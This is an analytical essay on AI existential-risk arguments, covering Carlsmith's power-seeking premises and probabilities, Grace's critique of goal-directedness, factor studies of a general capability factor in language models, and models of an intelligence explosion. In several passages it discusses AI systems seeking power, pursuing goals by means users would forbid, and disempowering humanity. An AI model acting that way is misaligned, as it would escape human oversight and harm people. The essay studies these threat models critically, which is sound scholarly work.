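The argument is still intelligible, so anyone who considers "intelligence" meaningless has to say which of these premises is false or doubtful. Adams's remarks about technical terms don't help with that.

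The rewriting also makes some premises look harder to establish. The premise about objectives is now plainly a claim about training. It has to cover how far ahead the systems plan as well as which goals they have, since, as Grace notes, a person who cares only about winning a timed game of chess has no reason to use that time to get money for improving their chess. A definition no longer supports the premise about prevailing. Carlsmith observes, for example, that an AI's skill at hacking has to be judged against the computer security of its time.

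The original list omitted the premise about speed, which was implicit in the word "superintelligence" because the word suggests a machine that is already far ahead of everybody when it arrives. Good explained how this could happen with his intelligence explosion, and David Chalmers later tried to extend the explanation to any ability that can amplify itself, so this premise can also be stated without the word. Carlsmith doesn't consider a sudden jump essential. But he thinks that if abilities grow gradually, people will probably see smaller failures first, such as AI systems that steal money, and may respond by recalling products, passing laws or signing treaties. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends a good deal on the speed, even for someone who thinks catastrophe is possible at any speed.

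### The vagueness of "goal-directed"

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objects that the argument now depends on a different vague term, "goal-directed". Her outline of the case for concern begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. She thinks the reasons for expecting this may apply to one sense of the term and the danger to another.

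One clear sense is utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever produces the most utility. A machine that did this would have reason to control almost anything that could help it. Even goals that look compatible can then conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes, but they might fight over the energy needed to make them.

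Customers want something less than a perfect maximiser. They want to give a system an objective and have it do the work. Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through one that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping your room at exactly 68 degrees. She calls anything short of a perfect maximiser a "pseudo-agent". This includes every real system and every person, because no physical machine could do all the calculations that perfect maximisation requires. She can imagine a robot that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would do its job in familiar rooms without looking for strange new ways to do it.

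The argument may have the same fault as the one about Anna's strength. Economic pressure favours systems that are goal-directed in the sense that they get the job done. Maximisers are goal-directed in a different sense, so although they are dangerous, it doesn't follow that economic pressure favours dangerous systems. It might even favour safer ones, since a system whose methods alarm customers will be harder to sell. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

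Grace doubts that pseudo-agents must turn themselves into maximisers, though some people expect them to because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A machine might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. She thinks most repairs would probably work better than this one, but nobody has shown how quickly they would happen or how extensive they would need to be before the machine became dangerous.

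Carlsmith had answered part of this objection before Grace published it. He says confusion about agency and related ideas is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. Borrowing an example Grace often uses, he notes that a fire reliably brings about a certain result and so satisfies many proposed definitions of an agent. His own standard is that a system must do something similar enough to planning a trip from New York to San Francisco that we can predict its behaviour from what it wants and believes. It doesn't have to maximise anything, and its objectives don't have to be simple, constant or long-term. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo meet this standard, but fires and thermostats don't.

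This fixes the meaning of the term, so the argument no longer needs to switch between two senses. But AlphaGo plans in this sense and has never sought power, so planning doesn't imply seeking power. Carlsmith therefore needs separate premises about power-seeking, which he provides.

A defender can also argue that the danger may begin well before the far end of Grace's spectrum. Grace herself says that humans may not be very far along it but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. The usefulness to which Yudkowsky and Soares appeal is also a matter of degree. A system that tries another way when it meets an obstacle is more useful than one that gives up, but some of those other ways will be ones its users would have forbidden. This is a good reason to expect systems more persistent than the tidying robot, but it doesn't show how persistent they will be, and Grace objects that the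 argument needs to establish this. When she wrote in August 2022, the best-known systems turned a prompt into text or a picture. Companies have since put great effort into systems that carry out long tasks, which confirms the demand for goal-directedness in the customers' sense.

### Probabilities in place of a proof

Carlsmith gives each of his premises a probability instead of claiming that it is true. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and he multiplies them together. The table compares his 2021 figures with those of a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, whom the company Good Judgment asked to assess the same premises in 2023.

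| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
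| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. He regarded this as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for AI catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology being built by companies like his new employer has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This claim is broader than his original one, which covered only power-seeking AI systems and only the period up to 2070.

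The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, higher than the 0.2% implied by their separate answers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports that their lower number made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but didn't change it much, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. He also considers the last premise largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill doesn't help much.

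A known weakness of multiplying like this is that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this was much of a check because he was already used to the longer version. Soares reviewed the report and put the risk above 77%. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% before he looked at Carlsmith's figures and later thought 4% was more accurate.

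These numbers are subjective estimates, not measurements. Carlsmith says his best guess in 2021 varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who himself estimates 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

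Even so, this disagreement is more useful than one about the meaning of "intelligence". Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about whether a trillion dollars' worth of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which he considers eight times as likely as they do. They can debate that by discussing computer security, governments and the control of weapons. So the defenders are right that the danger is a proper subject of study without an exact definition. But careful people working from the same premises have reached estimates of 0.2% and 77%, and we can't determine which is closer from Carlsmith's definitions or the theorem about utility. Anyone who claims near-certainty has to defend each premise with evidence about how AI systems behave and how people respond to them.

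## Whether AI capability is a single quantity

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research. Nobody can test a system on every such task, and a system that doesn't exist yet can't be tested at all. Whether these abilities rise and fall together therefore affects how well people can predict what a system can do, and whether it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another. Psychologists have disputed the same question about people for over a century, and since 2023 researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to language models.

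### How psychologists extract g

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general factor, now known as g. In his model, a pupil's mark in English depends on g, on a talent specific to English, and on luck. A test's "loading" measures how strongly its marks depend on g. The correlation between two tests is 1 if their marks rise in perfect step and 0 if the marks are unrelated. If the tests have nothing in common except g, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

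Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for English, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for music. The correlations are then

- English and mathematics: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- English and music: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- mathematics and music: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

A psychologist who knows only the correlations can calculate the loadings from them. The square of the English loading is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. A subject's squared loading is the share of the variation in its marks that g accounts for, which is 81% for English, 64% for mathematics and 49% for music. Researchers call the average, about 65%, the share of variance that the factor explains.

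With only three tests, a psychologist can usually find loadings that make a single-factor model fit, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. With more tests the model can fail, and according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), larger data sets did refute it. Psychologists kept g as the leading factor and added lesser ones to account for the remaining correlations.

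Several studies of AI use a simpler, related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that explains the most variance in them. If five tests all correlate at 0.5, the leading component explains 60% of the variance. But it would explain 20% even if the tests were uncorrelated, because each test contributes a fifth of the total.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) presents evidence that g is more than an artifact of one test. The leading component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores, different sets of tests yield versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g helps predict job performance and educational success. He distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a capacity inside people that causes it. Psychometric g is enough for forecasting, but anyone who expects an inventor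 to find the common ingredient of intelligence and increase it, which Hanson doubted would happen, must also assume psychological g.

### A common factor without a common cause

Shalizi argues that the usual evidence for g provides no information about causes. If a set of tests all correlate positively, the algebra guarantees a general factor that correlates positively with every test, whatever produced the correlations. In his example of car models, price, engine size, weight, length and horsepower tend to increase together, so the leading factor roughly measures a car's size. That factor is a useful summary, but it doesn't correspond to any component of the car.

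His most striking example adapts a model that Godfrey Thomson published in the 1910s. Shalizi simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 abilities each, all independent of one another. He then made up 11 tests, each of which added together hundreds of these abilities. Any two tests drew on some of the same abilities, so their scores correlated, although only three abilities figured in all 11 tests. A factor analysis found a general factor that explained 48% of the variance, and the results passed a standard check for having only one factor. (This was a lucky draw. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29%.)

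Test designers can also strengthen a general factor without meaning to. In another of Shalizi's simulations, one factor explained 56% of the variance in five made-up tests, and that share rose to 68% when he dropped the test that fitted worst. Psychologists do something similar when they reject new intelligence tests because they don't correlate with the old ones.

In other models, a general factor arises because abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to read, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. After some years, children who are ahead in one tend to be ahead in the other, even if the two began as separate skills. Psychologists call this mutualism, and some represent intelligence as a network of skills and facts that support one another, with g as an index of the whole network.

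Shalizi doesn't claim to have disproved g. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch that shows twelve o'clock. It may be twelve, but the watch is no evidence of that. He also concedes that thousands of independent abilities are not a serious account of thought. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) makes the related philosophical point that the evidence underdetermines the factor model. So finding a general factor in AI systems would not settle why their abilities are correlated.

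### Factor studies of language models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed results from HELM, a large collection of language tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and concluded that capability has several dimensions. The next year, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and found a dominant general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

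These results conflict less than they seem to, because three factors can correlate with one another, and a general factor can then summarise what they share. Burnell and colleagues also warned that the factors depend on the choice of tasks.

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch's 2025 analysis of the underlying data, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that the leading component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The next component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest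 were all from OpenAI.

Studies from 2026 have mostly found an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and that the data did not justify adding another. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the figure was 90%. His next component explained 6.6% and separated school arithmetic and programming from competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

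Krakauer also thinks the general factor has begun to decline. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. He takes this as a sign that AI systems are specialising, but the last group contains only four models, and he says he can't confirm the change statistically. With so few models, even random scores on four unrelated tests would typically produce a leading component that explains about 60% of the variance. Models released at around the same time also differ less in overall strength, so a general factor would explain less of the variance among them even if nothing else had changed.

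In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard of language models. They tested six possible structures and favoured one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. On answers kept out of the analysis, its predictions had an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for a structure with no general factor. The structure with no general factor was much worse at reproducing the correlations in the data. Hardy and colleagues caution that many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 independently built models would.

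### Why the scores rise together

Time explains part of the correlation between tasks. Among children between the ages of five and fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all correlate, because all three increase with age. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, which would really be age. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. When Krakauer subtracted the improvement expected from a model's release date, the share of variance explained by his leading component fell from 90% to 77%. That is still large, so time can't be the whole explanation.

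Model size is another part of the explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies looks like a stand-in for model size, much as Shalizi's leading factor for cars was a stand-in for car size. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in their scores to model size. They also found that the effect of size on raw benchmark scores varied a good deal with the benchmark and the kind of model, while its effect on the general factor was very stable.

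Engineers can choose a model's size, unlike "bigness" in cars, and when they increase it along with the training data, many abilities improve at once. This gives defenders of general intelligence some support. But a common cause of this sort is a feature of how companies build models, and it need not be a single ability that the models use for every task.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, performance on tasks that look unrelated depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming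 and office tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries seems stronger evidence, though such training might also help with other tasks.

Epoch suggests deciding between the two by finding a test unlike anything in the models' training and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two of the ARC-AGI tests with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The ARC-AGI tests are abstract puzzles based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. People did not necessarily prefer the models that did better on the puzzles. This is only weak evidence against the deep world, because popularity depends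 only partly on ability.

Scholars often interpret the same data according to what they already believe. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that people who think intelligence is one universal capacity see steady improvement across tasks as progress towards it, and regard superintelligence as the main danger. The same improvement looks like developers getting better at particular benchmarks to people who think there are many kinds of intelligence, and they expect various dangers that need separate remedies.

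### The software around the model

A single scale also requires agreement about what to measure. A language model needs software around it, often called a harness, that gives it information and carries out its actions. The same model might, for example, score 60% on a test of unfamiliar puzzle games with a basic harness and 95% with one that keeps better records of what the model has already tried.

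A model's capability is ambiguous unless we specify its harness, the software used to run it on a task. Suppose a model scores below 80% on a test with a basic harness and above 80% with a better one. A rival that scored 80% with the basic harness would rank above the model by the first figure and below it by the second, so testers would have to give all models the same harness to compare them fairly. But someone who wants to know how dangerous a system could be should care more about the higher figure, since a company or a criminal can choose whichever harness works best.

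### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that not even people have general intelligence. We are good at what helped our ancestors survive and fail to notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Bats and dolphins find their way by echo, which we do badly if at all.

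In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". He thinks a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

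Neither argument quite works. A cheap home computer could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, so Hassabis's criterion doesn't explain why people are more intelligent than home computers. The tiny fraction also matters less than it seems to. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10^308 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so learning one means memorising its complete list of answers. Being unable to handle most of these rules matters little, because hardly anybody will ever want to use them.

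Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. A simple version concerns prediction. If each of three days is either wet or dry, there are eight possible sequences. Suppose one forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight sequences, so if all eight are equally likely, neither forecaster is better. Any other method of predicting the third day from the first two would do equally well on average.

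The theorem assumes that all the sequences are equally likely. If the weather tends to persist, the first forecaster predicts better. The world has many regularities, and one learner can be better than another at exploiting nearly all the ones that matter to people. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people at every task they care about. It also doesn't show that definitions covering all computable problems are useless, as Goldfeder and colleagues suggest it does. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, so agents can have different average scores. A scale can also be useful even if no agent reaches the top of it.

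Their more practical argument is that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on a few tasks. They cite AlphaFold, which succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins because it was designed for that one purpose. They concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete. Language models trained on general text overtook many specialised language programs, which is evidence that learning tasks together can help. How far specialised systems will stay ahead probably depends on the task.

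Goldfeder and colleagues recommend replacing the goal of AGI with that of an AI that can quickly learn to surpass people at anything people can do, and at useful things they can't. This change does little to ease worries about catastrophe, because a machine that could quickly learn to surpass us at hacking, persuasion and military planning would be just as alarming if it were called specialised.

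### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that systems can have more or less general intelligence but deny that we can rank them all on one scale without being arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and any formula for weighing them has equally plausible alternatives that give very different results. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share.

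They caution both sides of the debate against judging general intelligence from a single result. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people see optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A high IQ test score is equally poor evidence that a machine is broadly capable. Such scores may go with other abilities in people, but we can't assume they do in a system with a completely different structure.

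The factor studies find strong correlations between benchmarks on very different subjects. This needn't contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. The models in those studies have similar designs and were trained on overlapping collections of text. If the sample also included chess programs, pocket calculators and people, much of the general factor would probably disappear, because a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't do the other tasks. So the studies justify ranking language models against one another, at least roughly, but they don't show where people belong in the ranking.

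If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a system that surpasses people in virtually all domains is less likely than one with exceptional strengths and a few lasting weaknesses. That makes Bostrom's kind of superintelligence harder to predict, but Carlsmith's argument needs only a system that excels at some of the tasks that bring power. Such a strange intelligence might be harder to prepare for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

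### Forecasting beyond the tests

A strong general factor helps forecast a model's results on some tasks from its results on others. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. If a new model has taken ten of the tests, the curves give a forecast of its score on an eleventh. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. A correlation of 0.68 means the ranking on one test accounts for about 46% of the variation in the ranking on another (0.68² ≈ 0.46). An index that combines many tests should predict better than a single test, but some forecasts will still be badly wrong.

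The index is less informative about the size of an improvement. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the spacing of other models depends on the assumptions behind the curves. If four successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, their scores grow exponentially, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which grow linearly and keep the systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale on which to place it. A ranking alone isn't enough, so a claim about exponential growth needs a quantity with meaningful units, such as the time a task takes.

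Forecasts are least reliable beyond the range of the tests. Children grow about six centimetres a year between the ages of five and fifteen, but extending that rate to age forty would wrongly predict a height of over three metres. Benchmarks also have ceilings, so a model with a perfect score could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Someone who learns that a new model has improved at mathematics and programming can reasonably expect it to do better on a science test as well. But concluding that a machine far beyond the top of every test could outwit all of humanity requires assuming that the same abilities keep rising together where nobody has measured them, and that these include the abilities needed to defeat people.

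## Whether AI can improve itself without limit

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good did not say how much each machine would improve on the last, or how quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010. Economists have since put the argument into equations, and in 2026 AI companies began publishing some of the numbers that go into those equations.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

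Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
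4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every step assumes there are no "defeaters", things that stop people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He deliberately leaves some obstacles to superintelligence out of this definition, because counting them all would make his conclusion almost trivial.

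One of his reasons for expecting AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He expects AI+ to follow because people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Some methods, such as copying a human brain, can't be extended, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be any cleverer. However, programmers can improve almost any program, and usually a learning algorithm too.

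The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the 49th machine in the series will be over a hundred times as intelligent as we are. But the thesis might be false. Chalmers considers the possibility that the gains run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, in which case no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than we are.

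He finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it shows only that a small difference can have a large effect once, while the thesis requires this to happen in every generation, even if the problems get harder.

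Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose machines design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. After the first doubling they run twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year and the one after that six months. An infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. The laws of physics would stop this at some point, though Chalmers thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the limit. Faster machines could therefore have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if gains in intelligence ran out.

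### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers knew that many people doubt whether intelligence is a single measurable thing, so he restated the argument without the concept of intelligence. The new version relies on two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that we can build systems with more G than we have, and a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons, and a large enough increase in G must bring an increase in H. If two such capacities exist and no defeater intervenes, both G and H will explode. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G.

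This version is valid, and Adams's complaint about the word "intelligence" doesn't affect it. But its premises need evidence. A machine might become extremely good at programming without becoming any better at diplomacy. Chalmers replies that the machine needs only to become better at *building* systems that have H. Somebody who is hopeless at chess can write a program that beats every human player. Chalmers also points out that G doesn't have to amplify itself forever; in the example with gains of 10%, 49 generations are enough.

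G also needs a meaningful unit, because any claim about exponential growth requires one. Chalmers notes that if the argument works for one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure for which it fails. For example, successive machines might be at levels 2, 4, 8 and 16, with the level doubling forever. If we instead score each machine as 1 minus 1/level, the same machines score 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.94, and none ever reaches 1.

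Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail to happen into three classes:

- structural obstacles: no interesting capacity amplifies itself, because we are already near the upper limit, because we can't build anything better than ourselves, or because the gains diminish
- correlation obstacles: some capacity amplifies itself, but the capacities we care about don't rise with it
- manifestation obstacles: people or machines could build better successors but don't, because of disasters, scarce resources, laws or lack of motivation

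He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. But he thinks that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be motivation. People might ban the research, for example, or a machine might conclude that a more intelligent successor would not be in its interests.

### What happens if design gets harder

The writer Ramez Naam argued against the idea of proportionate gains with a comparison from chemistry, which the essayist Gwern quotes. Chemists can now buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still find it hard to simulate molecules, because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest methods take four times as much work for a problem twice as large. Naam reasoned that if designing minds is like this, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor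 only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure must be too low. The team built a machine more intelligent than itself, so with the same resources the machine should be able to design at least its own equal. But we can keep Naam's assumption about difficulty and start from what the team achieved. Call the team's level 1 and the machine's level 2, and let the difficulty of designing a machine be the square of its level. The team could handle a difficulty of 2² = 4. The machine is twice as able, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and build a machine of level √8 ≈ 2.83. That machine can handle a difficulty of 4 × 2.83 ≈ 11.3 and build one of level 3.36. The levels keep rising but never reach 4.

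The result depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows:

| Difficulty grows in proportion to | Levels, starting with the team | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| the level | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| the level to the power 1.1 | 1, 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| the level to the power 1.5 | 1, 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 |
| the level squared | 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |

Chalmers's thesis is true only in the top row. With a power of 1.1, the gains shrink in every generation and there is a ceiling, but the ceiling is 2,048 times the team's level. So diminishing returns and a limit on growth don't rule out superintelligence. Both sides need to know the power for designing minds, which we can't work out from chemistry. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), a reply to Naam, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by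 multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

The calculation also assumes that every generation has the same computers, money and time. Suppose each machine has twice as many computers as its designer, and that doubling the computers is as useful as doubling the ability. Even if the difficulty grows with the square of the level, the machine of level 2 can then handle a difficulty of 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and build a machine of level 4. With twice as many computers again, that machine can handle 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and build one of level 8. The levels double forever, as in the top row of the table.

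Resources have been growing at about this pace. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. So far, people have paid for that growth, largely in the hope of future profits. The growth becomes part of the feedback loop if better AI earns the money for more computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in their models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and note that the loop could break. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers would class such opposition as a manifestation obstacle.

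### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also criticised the theorems about power-seeking, thinks that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the view that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad breaks this view into three claims, which specify a quantity (here general intelligence), predict that its growth will accelerate, and predict that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. He argues that the view depends on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

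The history of research gives Thorstad some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1% increase in the stock of ideas has led to far less than a 1% increase in the discovery of new ones. Steady progress has therefore required more and more researchers.

One reply is that a better AI system may be better at AI research, whereas better wheat doesn't make anyone much better at breeding wheat. This is a good reason not to apply the historical figures directly to AI, but it doesn't show whether this feedback is strong enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

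A defender can also say that self-improvement much weaker than the kind Thorstad argues against would still be worrying. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes an explosion from cases in which self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress, or accelerates it briefly before fizzling out. If AI tripled the speed of research once and then had no further effect on the pace, there would be no explosion, but governments would have one year to prepare for what they had expected to take three.

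Two of the researchers who wrote Cunningham's paper take a middle position in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, such as a shortage of data or computing power. They don't consider the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Thorstad could accept all this, because his complaint is that people who predict an explosion haven't supported the prediction, and saying that one can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim.

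### How strong the feedback has to be

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. According to the note for METR, some mean any case in which AI helps to improve AI, some mean growth faster than exponential, and others mean AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, stay the same.

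In their basic model, progress consists of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability. Each improvement can make the next one easier or harder to find, and it also makes AI systems more capable, which helps them find it. The researchers measure each of these effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

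Suppose that raising efficiency by 1% directly speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The same 1% gain also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. The total is 0.6%. Discovery speeds up by less than efficiency rises, so efficiency's percentage growth slows. Now suppose AI systems become so useful in research that each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 1.25%. The total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.2%, and percentage growth accelerates. The dividing line is a total of exactly 1%, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

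Below that line, efficiency can still increase forever at a falling percentage rate, because every discovery adds to the earlier ones. Above it, if the total stayed at 1.2%, efficiency would in theory become infinite within a finite time, which is impossible for any real machine. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay on LessWrong, summarises a similar model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which software growth on a fixed stock of computers either keeps accelerating or dies out. Even accelerating growth eventually dies out, because the returns must worsen at some point.

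This condition shows why Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified. The total could be below 1% even if AI systems did all the research and did it better than people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a "reproduction number", which must exceed 1 for improvements to amplify themselves, much as an epidemic grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In its simplest model, a lab can become more productive and make faster progress without changing this number, so fast progress is not in itself evidence of an explosion.

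Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. These are roughly Chalmers's G and H. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, for instance because AI systems learn quickly only where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics.

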